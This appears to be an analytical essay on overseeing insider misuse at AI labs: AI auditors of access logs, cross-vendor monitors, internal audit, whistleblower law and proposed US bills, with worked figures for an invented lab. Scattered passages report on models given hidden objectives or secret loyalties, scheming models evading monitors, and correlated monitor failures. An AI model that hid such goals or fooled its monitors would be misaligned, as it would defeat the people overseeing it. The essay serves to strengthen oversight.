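Testers do better if they can examine a model's internals and training data. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams did, but the fourth, which could only chat with the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. An outside auditor who can only chat with a model has the same limits as the fourth team.

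A lab also needs to know that the model it tested is the one reading the logs. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) explains that sophisticated attackers might one day modify the company's models after training to serve the attackers' goals. By October 2026 Anthropic had built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. It had also begun signing all the text that passes between its models and its internal systems, and had found one harmless fault that way. This kind of check would reveal that someone had swapped in a tampered copy, but it would not help if the model was already disloyal when the lab approved it.

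### Thompson's problem and Wheeler's remedy

An inspection is only as trustworthy as the tools used to do it. This will be a problem for AI labs, because they will be tempted to use their current model to check the next one. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made this point about software in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was the compiler, the tool that turns the code people write into code a computer can run. A rigged compiler could add a hidden flaw to the programs it builds, including new versions of itself, and someone could read every line of the code people wrote for those programs without finding anything wrong.

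Anthropic set up a review of its training data to catch serious problems that Claude could detect. The review found nothing that existing checks had missed, and Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later run on a sample again flagged nothing. Most likely there was little to find, but the results can't rule out that the reviewing model had the same hidden flaw as the data and so missed it.

In the 2000s, the computer scientist David Wheeler worked out a way to check a compiler for hidden tampering. The checker builds the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler made by somebody else, then uses the result to build the same source code again. If nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler, this final version should match it bit for bit. If they match, people can go back to reading the source code with some confidence that it describes what the compiler actually does. The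 second compiler can be slow or even flawed, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick as the first.

Nobody can apply this method exactly to AI models, because no written code explains their behaviour and two companies' models will never match bit for bit. A lab can only compare the models' judgments. Suppose two models from different makers each read the lab's 200 privileged sessions a week and disagree about four, few enough for a person to examine properly. If the lab's own model had been trained to ignore one administrator, and the other model flagged that administrator's theft, a person would review the disagreement.

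Whether two models are independent enough depends partly on what the lab is worried about. Using a second model from another company protects well against a secret loyalty, because someone who tampered with the lab's own model would have to tamper with the other one too, and a foreign developer has little reason to make its model loyal to the lab's head of security. When a reader worried that a scheming model would not report itself, OpenAI's researcher said on LessWrong that the company checks each session several times with different monitors, including older models. Older models help with that problem, but they give less protection against a dishonest insider because the same company trained them.

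Older or smaller related models may even inherit a fault. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model could acquire another model's preference, such as a fondness for owls, by training on number strings the other had generated. This happened when both models started from the same base model, but not when their base models differed.

Using models from different makers gives much less protection against ordinary mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got an answer wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. This is unsurprising, since companies train their models on much of the same text. A cover story that fools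 one model may well fool the other, and both may wrongly flag the same night-shift engineer. The lab's real figures would then be closer to the third row of the earlier table than to the second.

### Two models at one lab

Suppose the security team uses the lab's own model to read the live logs, and internal audit uses a model from another maker to read the copy that the accountants keep. Few labs would send their logs to a competitor, so the second model should be an open-weight one, which the lab can download and run on its own machines. Neither department can change the other's instructions or threshold, and every alert goes to both. Internal audit also sends the fingerprint of each new set of instructions to the outside parties who already witness the lab's log.

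A security administrator who turned off the first model would still have to get past the second, so defeating both would usually take an accomplice in internal audit. This makes the collusion threshold two, but it falls back to one if the administrator can keep the theft out of the log or write a note that both models accept. Planting violations with convincing cover stories would help the lab estimate how often such notes work.

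The lab would then still have to trust the makers of the two models, whoever decides which events enter the log, the staff who maintain the machines the models run on, and the people who read the alerts. Even if both models work properly and flag the same theft, the alerts will go no further if the person on duty in each department has learned to expect false alarms.

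## Proposals for outside oversight inside AI labs, 2025 to 2026

The people who read an auditing model's alerts work for the lab, and ultimately for its chief executive. The chief executive could ask a security administrator for a private copy of an unreleased model, or ask an insider-risk analyst what a difficult board member has been writing to colleagues. The administrator may find the request odd but will probably assume that the boss is entitled to make it, and the action will be logged as approved. The collusion threshold is nominally two, but the second person needs no bribe and may not know that anything is wrong.

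Peter Williams had this kind of authority over the investigator at Trenchant. Davidson and colleagues thought a senior executive at a lab might be able to give a model a secret loyalty. More checks by other employees can't fully solve the problem, because an executive can reassign or dismiss the checkers. The checkers have to be people the executive can't dismiss, which leaves the board, the government, and employees whom the law protects when they speak up.

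### An audit team that reports to the board

In most listed companies, an internal audit department checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee, instead of to management. Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI labs should have one too. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the company's risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how reliable that assessment is.

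A lab's auditors could check whether it keeps the promises in its safety framework, such as pausing development if its safeguards are inadequate. Staff have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, because a pause would be very expensive. The auditors could also hire outsiders to test the lab's security by attacking it, and receive reports from whistleblowers.

Schuett gives the example of OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Some directors reportedly felt that he had withheld information from them. Altman returned within days, and a law firm's review later concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. An audit team would have given the directors another source of information, though Schuett doesn't claim that it would have changed the outcome.

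Internal auditors in other industries have caught executives committing fraud. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit at the telecommunications company WorldCom, found that the company had inflated its profits by recording billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investments. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, was one of her bosses and asked her to postpone the work. Her team carried on, partly at night, and she went to the chairman of the board's audit committee. The board dismissed Sullivan, who later pleaded guilty to fraud. WorldCom's outside accountants had missed the scheme. But the case doesn't show how often internal audit succeeds, because an auditor who agreed to wait would probably not have become famous.

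### How a lab could build one

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses what auditors at a lab could examine. They could audit the models, the systems around them (such as access controls, logs and protection of the weights), or how the company makes decisions, including who may override a safety rule. Audits of decision-making are the cheapest, but they can miss what happens on the company's systems. Equifax, the credit bureau, for example, had written policies for handling security incidents but failed to patch known flaws that intruders exploited in 2017. An audit of systems would have the best chance of exposing an executive who misused access, and ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills for it.

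The lab could staff the audit team with its own employees, which keeps secrets inside the company but invites the complaint that it is auditing itself. An outside firm looks more independent, but the lab would have to share its secrets with it. Gomez and colleagues favour a compromise in which an employee runs the audits and brings in outside specialists.

Outside reviewers may see very little of a lab's evidence. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions and did not inspect the underlying sensitive evidence. That may be a reasonable way to judge how a model behaves, but it would be a poor way to investigate an executive who approves the responses.

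Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model appears roughly every 110 days, so three might come out between audits. After an incident, a lab could order a quick review, which takes six to eight weeks. It could also use software that tests its controls continuously, but somebody has to audit the software as well, and Gomez and colleagues mention the danger of an "infinite regress" of oversight.

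Auditors normally have unrestricted access to a company's information. A lab might hesitate to give them logs or model weights, but without logs auditors could confirm only that a rule was well designed, not that anybody followed it. One solution is to let auditors read sensitive records for a limited time on monitored machines. OpenAI did something similar when it gave Apollo Research, a safety lab, limited access to the written reasoning of two OpenAI models.

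The board checks the auditors. Under the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global body, the board should approve the hiring and removal of the head of audit, and an independent assessor must review the department at least once every five years. Five years is a long time in AI, and the review may not reveal that auditors avoided an awkward subject, because it checks whether they follow professional standards. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors. If the chief executive also controls the board, the auditors have nobody to appeal to inside the company.

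Schuett wrote in the 2024 revision of the article that, judging by public information, no leading AI developer appeared to have an internal audit function. A year later, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checked a lab's governance as a whole. Google's parent company and Meta do have internal audit departments, as large listed companies generally do, but this doesn't show that their auditors examine who can use an unreleased model.

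### Six companies and a December deadline

The White House has pushed labs towards similar oversight. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary safety accord (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). On December 3 they agreed on deadlines. By December 31 each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. By January 31, 2027, each must also set standards for its internal controls and create an independent committee to review whether it is keeping to the accord, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

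The accord carries no penalties for missing a date, and the signatories have not fully defined the "key areas" that the new controls should monitor. An auditor could therefore satisfy the accord by testing models without asking who has been using them. Each company also hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's polluting plants did before the reform. Schuett notes a worry from financial auditing that being seen to have an audit can matter more to a company's reputation than what the auditors do.

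The independent committee might matter more than the auditor. If the chief executive chooses the committee's members, it will probably be about as independent as the existing board. If someone else chooses them and they receive the auditor's report directly, they could ask about executives' access even though the accord doesn't require it.

### Evaluators with the law behind them

A chief executive would find it harder to ignore evaluators who had legal powers. In September 2026, Senator Adam Schiff endorsed "truly independent monitors" within AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside labs.

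Members of Congress have put forward three main bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill, which Bot Mutiny summarises in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

| Proposal | Who would examine the lab | Who could act on the findings |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators based inside the company | The Commerce Secretary, who could block a model's release |
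| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | The government, whose approval a lab would need before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (as revised by Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | The government, which could block dangerous models, though without binding federal safety standards |
| Amodei's plan | Evaluators inside labs, plus outside testers | The government, which could block risky training |
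| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom labs may pay | The government, but only if a model posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage |

Of the three bills, only SAFE would have the government do the testing itself. Supporters of verification organisations hope for a competitive market. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes the idea, wants verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes", as quoted by Capitol Releases. Competition might improve verifiers' methods, but if labs can choose among them, verifiers may also compete to be lenient, as Gujarat's auditors seem to have done. Anthropic's draft bars payments that depend on an evaluation's results, which would stop a lab from paying only for a good report but not from hiring a different verifier the next year. Assigning verifiers at random and paying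 them from a common fund would deal with both problems.

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the bills mainly concern the testing of models, and none gives evaluators an explicit right to read logs of what employees or executives do. SAFE would require tests before a lab uses a model internally, when an executive might misuse it without the public knowing that it exists. But those tests would show what the model can do, not whether the chief executive had used it with its safeguards switched off.

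SAFE would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing office, CAISI, require labs to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". A determined official might use this to demand executives' access records, though a lab's lawyers could argue that it covers only oversight of AI systems. It would be better for the bill to settle the matter, for example by giving evaluators a read-only copy of the privileged-access log, with no exemption for executives, to compare with fingerprints of the log held outside the lab.

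Evaluators would also need somebody willing to act on their findings. Anthropic's draft would give them 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, but an executive who already had a copy of the model would not need that long to misuse it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out a related weakness in a different proposal. Under that proposal, the government's evaluators couldn't block a release, and a lab could go ahead if they missed their deadline, so the rule's strength would depend on the government's testing staff.

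In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the SAFE sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers over dangerous models. The emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most of the rest would take effect 18 months after signing, which would be September 2028 if the president signed the bill in March 2027. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

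### Laws that already cover internal use

States have moved faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that state bills that stayed close to companies' existing practices became law, while the most demanding ones failed.

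California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some of what happens inside a lab. If a company develops the most powerful models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased model weights from both insiders and outsiders, and how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The company must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use.

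But the company writes the summaries. SB 53 also requires it to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, but stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury. A security chief's secret sale of a model would therefore not automatically be reportable. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. One of those choices is how much detail to demand in the summaries.

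New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law more closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to protect unreleased models against insider threats, including sabotage or escape by the models themselves. Gomez and colleagues explain that signatories must also make somebody responsible for assuring the board that the company's handling of serious risks is adequate. An internal audit team is an obvious choice, but the code leaves the arrangement to the company.

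None of these rules gives an outsider a standing right to read a lab's access logs, although EU officials can demand documents. In most cases, the authorities will learn of an executive's misconduct only if an employee tells them.

### Whistleblowers and leak hunters

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

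This is a narrow recusal rule. It doesn't exclude a friend of the accused officer or an insider-risk analyst who can read the channel's messages. The law's protection also depends on what the employee has seen. An executive who reads a rival's private messages is misusing access, but is probably not creating a catastrophic danger, which the law defines as a risk to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who reported that executive would have to rely on other laws. California's general whistleblower law protects staff who report suspected lawbreaking to the government, and New York's covers many disclosures to supervisors and public bodies.

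The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would have extended such protections against retaliation nationwide, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. It was the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act.

Such protections conflict with the work of an insider-risk team, because a whistleblower and a leaker may both open a sensitive document on the lab's computers, copy part of it and send it to somebody outside. A leak search like OpenAI's could identify either of them, but it can't distinguish good reasons for talking from bad ones.

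OpenAI's dismissal of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 shows how hard it can be to tell discipline for a leak from retaliation for raising security concerns. The company accused him of leaking. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had earlier sent the board a memo criticising OpenAI's security, and that human resources had reprimanded him for it. He said the supposed leak was a document about safety preparations that he had shown to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because OpenAI judged the leak and was also the subject of the memo.

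Fear of such searches could silence people who have never leaked anything, so an executive with something to hide would benefit even if the searches never identified anybody. In the earlier example of an illegal programme known to 50 people, each had a 2% chance of reporting it, and the chance that at least one would do so was 64%. If leak hunting halved each person's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one report would fall to about 39%.

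The lab could require an outside lawyer to approve each leak search, rather than ban them all, because it still needs to catch people who sell its secrets. The lawyer would refuse any search for the source of a complaint to the authorities, and would take special care if the leaked material accused the person who asked for the search. The lab could also host its anonymous channel on machines that its staff can't read. Under American law, an employee who gives a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected crime, is immune from trade-secret liability. A lab could remind staff of this when it announces that it monitors them.

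Press stories are harder to judge because legal protection for their sources varies by location. SB 53 does not protect employees who go to a journalist. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protect public disclosure in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. If employees in a lab's San Francisco and Paris offices spoke to a journalist for the same article, only the Paris employee might be protected.

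### Who would watch the evaluators?

Probably the most serious objection to government evaluators is that they would give the government new power over the labs. An official who could read a lab's logs and stop its releases could punish a company that had offended the president, or learn how to get an unreleased model's help. The president can fire the Commerce Secretary at will, and the dismissals of inspectors general in 2025 suggest that evaluators who annoyed a president might soon be fired too.

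But without outside evaluators, the same knowledge and power stay with a few executives. Whether evaluators help depends partly on whether one person can control both them and the executives. Legislators could reduce that risk by giving the power to inspect and the power to block to different agencies, and by sending evaluators' findings to Congress as well as the Commerce Department. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so California's attorney general could still act if federal evaluators did nothing. The evaluators' access would also need to be logged, with a copy of the log kept outside the lab and the agency, so that each could catch the other misusing that access.

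Regulatory capture, in which big companies shape the rules to suit themselves, is a more familiar danger. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) offers some evidence for the objection, arguing that Anthropic's draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The SAFE and MONITOR bills are much stricter, so companies' support for regulation has not yet let them write it.

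Evaluators could also grow too close to the labs after they start work. American bank supervisors have long placed examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned from David Beim, a finance professor, found that its examiners had often been too deferential to the banks. An AI evaluator might be even more tempted to please a lab that could offer a much better-paid job. Nuclear regulators keep resident inspectors at power plants but limit how long each can stay at one plant. AI evaluators could also rotate between labs, and wait a year or two before working for one they had inspected.

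Labs will have good reason to worry about secrecy, since an evaluator could turn out to be a spy, as Hanssen was. In the earlier example, 64 people had permanent privileged access, so giving four evaluators the same rights would increase the number of people able to steal the model by about 6%. Evaluators who could read the logs but not copy the weights or change any settings would not add to that number, but they would still learn what the lab was building. Rotating evaluators between labs, which helps prevent capture, might also let them carry ideas from one lab to another.

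Ten evaluators at each of six labs, at $500,000 a year each, would cost a modest $30 million a year. Delays could cost much more. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, and Schuett thinks an internal audit might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in the tests. Companies racing to release models will resent such delays, although a rushed release can also be expensive. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

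Evaluators could check executives' access without delaying a release, because they could read the logs while the lab kept working. But they would need to understand the logs, and Schuett notes that few people know both AI and auditing. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five leading labs. A single government team could learn how all of them work, but a president could also stop the checks by dismissing that team.

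## One imagined lab under each arrangement: a comparison with numbers

No organisation is known to have tried all of these arrangements on the same offence, so the comparison below uses an invented lab with invented figures. The lab has three administrators with full rights over its systems, an insider-risk team of eight, a security chief who manages all of them, and a chief executive above the security chief. The administrators carry out 200 privileged sessions a month, compared with 200 a week at the lab in earlier examples.

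The misconduct is the same in all three versions: an administrator searches colleagues' messages six times in one month, in a separate session each time, for somebody's private ends. In the first version, the administrator acts alone and gives the reason as "mail server maintenance". In the second, the security chief wants to know what a rival for promotion has been writing, and orders the searches as part of a confidential inquiry. In the third, the chief executive wants to know which employees have been talking to a critical board member, and passes the order down through the security chief. The administrator believes the orders in the second and third versions are proper, so the log shows a case number and an approval.

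Suppose that when the administrator acts alone, a careful half-hour review of one of these sessions reveals its purpose 50% of the time, and a five-minute reading reveals it 20% of the time. An order from above makes the searches look legitimate, so suppose it cuts those rates by a factor of five, to 10% and 4%. Suppose also, for now, that nobody deletes log entries.

The collusion threshold below is the number of people who must knowingly cooperate for the culprit to have a better than even chance of escaping notice. An administrator who follows an order in good faith doesn't count.

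| Arrangement, used alone | Administrator acts alone | Security chief orders it | Chief executive orders it | Threshold (administrator, security chief, chief executive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and compulsory leave | Unlikely; a colleague covering the leave, up to a year later | Unlikely; the chief's deputy, up to a year later | No; nobody takes over the chief executive's work | 1, 1, 1 |
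| Rival team (internal audit) | 74%; an auditor, within a week | 22%; an auditor, within a week | 22%, but the auditors answer to the chief executive | 2, 1, 1 |
| Random review of 10% | 26%; a reviewer from another department, within two weeks | 6%; the same reviewers | 6%, but the reviewers answer to the chief executive | 1, 1, 1 |
| Planted tests | 88%; the insider-risk team, within a week | 31%, but the team answers to the security chief | 31%, but the team would report it to the security chief | 2, 1, 1 |
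| Outside record-holder | No; nobody reads the entries | No | No | 1, 1, 1 |
| Public figures | No; the total hardly changes | No | No | 1, 1, 1 |
| AI auditor | 90%; the insider-risk team, within a day | 18%, but the alert goes to the chief's own team | 18%, with the same problem | 2, 1, 1 |
| Outside inspector | 98%; the inspector, within a month | 74%; the inspector, within a month | 74%; the inspector, who tells the board | 2, 2, 2 |

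Rotation does badly because the searches leave no unfinished work for a successor to find. The rival team does better because it spends five minutes on every session, which takes about 17 hours a month. Random review takes only ten hours, half an hour for each of 20 sessions, but usually misses the improper ones. With planted tests, the insider-risk team reads every session and the decoys keep its members alert, so the table uses a 30% success rate per session for them instead of 20%.

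The outside record-holder would notice a deleted entry within minutes, but no one has deleted anything. The published total would rise from about 200 sessions to 206, but chance alone moves it by about 14 in either direction. The AI auditor has a single 90% chance of catching the six sessions, rather than a separate chance for each, because a model that accepts an excuse once will probably accept it every time.

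The inspector is a full-time employee of a board committee and spends half an hour on every session. The inspector can also question whoever ordered a search, so the table doubles the success rate for ordered searches from 10% to 20%. But the 98% and 74% figures assume that the six sessions are independent chances. If the same person reads all six and misunderstands the first, both bosses would probably go undetected, and the true figures could be as low as 50% and 20%.

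### How long real cases took

The closest real offences are 12 cases since 2003 in which NSA staff deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems, described in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley from the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013). On his first day with access, one serviceman searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. A review of the search logs found the searches four days later. Log reviews or audits also uncovered three of the other cases.

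Without such a review, misuse could last much longer. One employee had listened to women's phone calls for about five years before one of the women told a colleague that she suspected it. Another admitted in 2011, shortly before a lie-detector test, that he had looked up his girlfriend's number in 2004. The letter describes no case in which a superior ordered the search, perhaps because none occurred or because searches approved by a superior never looked like misuse.

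Fraud by senior people also tends to take longer to discover. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases. The median fraud by an ordinary employee lasted eight months before discovery, compared with 14 months for a manager and 23 for an owner or executive. The median was seven months for frauds detected by automated monitoring, 12 for those detected through tips and 18 for those found by external auditors.

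Organisations that used surprise audits found frauds after eight months, and those without them after 16. For job rotation or compulsory leave, the figures were eight and 12 months. These gaps probably overstate what the controls achieve, since organisations that adopt them may be better run in other ways. The survey also excludes frauds that nobody found.

Noticing an executive's misconduct doesn't guarantee consequences. According to ACFE, organisations dismissed 75% of the employees who committed fraud but only 52% of the owners and executives, and 12% of the owners and executives received no punishment. The thresholds in the table therefore make any arrangement whose findings go to the culprit look better than it is.

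Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those came from employees. The table leaves out the administrator's doubts, which might be the best chance of catching either boss. In the arrangement with an inspector, an administrator who thinks an order is odd can report it to the inspector, but in most of the other arrangements the obvious person to tell is the security chief.

### Five record-holders with one employer

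The lab could try to improve on these figures by adding more watchers. In the earlier example, five outsiders held the lab's log, each with an independent 10% chance of being corruptible, so the chance that at least three of them were corruptible was about 0.9%.

Now suppose all five work for the same accounting firm, and there is a 5% chance that its management, afraid of losing the lab as a client, puts irresistible pressure on all of them. In the other 95% of cases, the risk is still 0.86%. The total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8%, nearly seven times as high.

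| Holders | No shared pressure | 1% chance of shared pressure | 5% chance of shared pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five must be corrupt | 0.9% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| Five of nine must be corrupt | 0.09% | 1.1% | 5.1% |

With the 5% chance of shared pressure, increasing the number of holders from five to nine reduces the risk only from 5.8% to 5.1%. Keeping five holders but choosing them so that the chance of shared pressure falls to 1% reduces the risk to 1.8%. The lab might choose an accountant, an insurer, a university, a regulator and a rival lab, because no single employer or client could put pressure on all of them.

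Engineers call this problem common-cause failure. Nuclear plants install spare pumps, but a flood or a design fault can disable both the main pump and its spare. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report that for one type of pump failure, about 1% of failures in a pair disable both pumps. In the example with five accountants, the shared pressure accounts for about a third of each person's risk of corruption (5 percentage points out of 14.5). That is far more than for the pumps, but a culprit, unlike a flood, will look for a weakness that several people share.

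AI auditors may be even less independent. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) use the engineers' method to estimate how much extra auditors add. If the mistakes of n auditors have a correlation of ρ, the group is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent auditors. With a correlation of 0.5, five auditors are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of auditors can be equivalent to more than two. They cite an earlier finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

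Their model also compares two ways of spending money on independence. An outside firm that uses the same family of AI model as the system it audits catches and reports 8.9% of the faults that are hardest for it to catch. An internal team with a different kind of checker and tamper-proof records catches and reports 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the model's inputs instead of measuring them, so the exact figures mean little. The ranking depends less on those choices. It suggests that an outside auditor with the wrong tools can be a poor purchase.

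A software experiment suggests the same. Nogueira and colleagues had 12 AI models write programs for 224 problems (*Builder, Defender, Breaker*, 2026). Combining five of the programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their mistakes had been independent. Decades earlier, Knight and Leveson found that programs people wrote separately to the same specification also often failed on the same inputs.

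More watchers can make security worse, as the political scientist Scott Sagan argued about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). According to Ghaffarzadegan's summary in *How a System Backfires*, extra guards can introduce errors that disable the whole system, leave the work to one another, or encourage the organisation to take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supported two of these three effects, but a simulation can show only that they are possible. At the imagined lab, eight analysts who all receive the same alert might each assume that another has dealt with it.

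### Four arrangements with different weaknesses

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes defence in depth, which means having several protections so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. This works best if the protections fail for different reasons. The lab could add arrangements in this order, with each one closing a gap that the previous ones left open:

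| Added in turn | Gap it closes | Chance that someone notices the administrator acting alone | Chance that someone notices either boss's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside record-holder | An administrator could delete the entries | 0% | 0% |
| AI auditor | Nobody read the entries | 90% | 18% |
| Random review of 10% | One good excuse could fool the model every time | 93% | 23% |
| Outside inspector | The people who received the findings answered to the bosses | 99.9% | 80% |

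The record-holder detects nothing in the table, but the rows below its own depend on it. Without it, an administrator could delete the six entries before anyone read them, and every threshold of two for an administrator would fall to one. The last row works only if the model's alerts and the reviewers' findings go to the inspector as well as to the insider-risk team.

The 99.9% is too high, because it assumes that the model, the reviewers and the inspector make independent mistakes. Suppose that one time in ten the culprit has a forged case file good enough to convince all three. The chances then fall to about 90% for the administrator and 72% for either boss. The inspector could reduce that risk by checking the file against something the culprit didn't write, such as the original complaint.

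The administrator would now need two accomplices, the inspector and someone on the insider-risk team, to have a better than even chance of escaping detection, so the threshold is three people. For the security chief or the chief executive, the threshold is still two, because only the inspector is likely to see through their orders. A second inspector would raise that to three, provided that the same board committee didn't appoint both.

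Even then, three people could agree to cheat. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) similarly argues that institutional oversight in general can't make failure impossible, but does make it harder for one person to fail unnoticed and for several people to do so together.

### What the combination costs

The inspector's work takes the most time. At half an hour for each of 200 sessions, it comes to 100 hours a month, most of a full-time job, to watch three people. Random review takes another ten hours. If the AI auditor wrongly flags 1% of innocent sessions, it raises about two false alarms a month, which add about four hours at two hours each.

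The inspector could instead read only the sessions logged as searches of people's messages. If there are 40 of those, the inspector's share falls to 20 hours, and the combination takes about 34 hours a month instead of 114. The chance of catching an improper order from the security chief hardly changes, because a search that looks legitimate to the administrator would still be logged as a search of messages. If the chief told the administrator to record it as maintenance, the administrator would know something was wrong. An administrator acting alone could still disguise a search that way, but there would be a 93% chance that the model or the random reviewers would flag it.

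Making such controls work probably takes more hours than this. In June 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA began 40 measures to tighten its security, including a rule that two people must be present in its data centres. The Department of Defense Inspector General reported in August 2016 that the agency had only partly carried out the two-person rule and had not reduced its number of privileged users. Auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

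Delay matters most in an emergency. Suppose the lab has 24 emergencies a year and requires receipts from three of the five outside holders before anyone can use break-glass access. If each holder is reachable 90% of the time, too few will answer about once in five years, compared with more than twice a year if the lab relied on a single holder. But this calculation also assumes that each holder's availability is independent of the others', and a fault in the lab's own network could cut off all five when the engineers needed them.

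Facebook had a similar experience in 2021, when maintenance work disconnected its data centres. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work*, the company's Santosh Janardhan said its protections against unauthorised access had slowed the recovery, but he thought better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

The lab can avoid much of this trade-off by treating repairs and message searches differently. An engineer repairing a failed server shouldn't have to wait for an outsider, so the lab could let the work begin, alert the inspector immediately and review the whole session the next day. A search of somebody's messages can nearly always wait until morning, so the lab could require the inspector's approval before every search. This would prevent some improper searches instead of only discovering them afterward.

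The remaining burden falls on the staff. Because there are only three administrators, each year random reviewers would examine about 80 of each administrator's sessions, and each administrator would also have to explain about eight false alarms. An administrator who has done nothing wrong may reasonably resent this, so the lab should close false alarms quickly and tell applicants about the scrutiny before they take the job.

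Reviewing searches could also expose private messages to more people. Twelve people at the lab can already obtain them: the administrators, the insider-risk team and the security chief. Adding six reviewers and an inspector would bring the total to 19. It would be 13 if, as suggested earlier, the reviewers don't see the messages and the inspector opens them only when the stated reason for a search doesn't make sense.

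After 90 days, the lab could also tell employees that somebody had searched their messages and give them the stated reason, unless the inspector agreed to a longer delay for a continuing investigation. This would take almost no staff time. The rival for promotion or the board member's friends would know better than any reviewer whether the reason made sense, and could take their doubts to the inspector.
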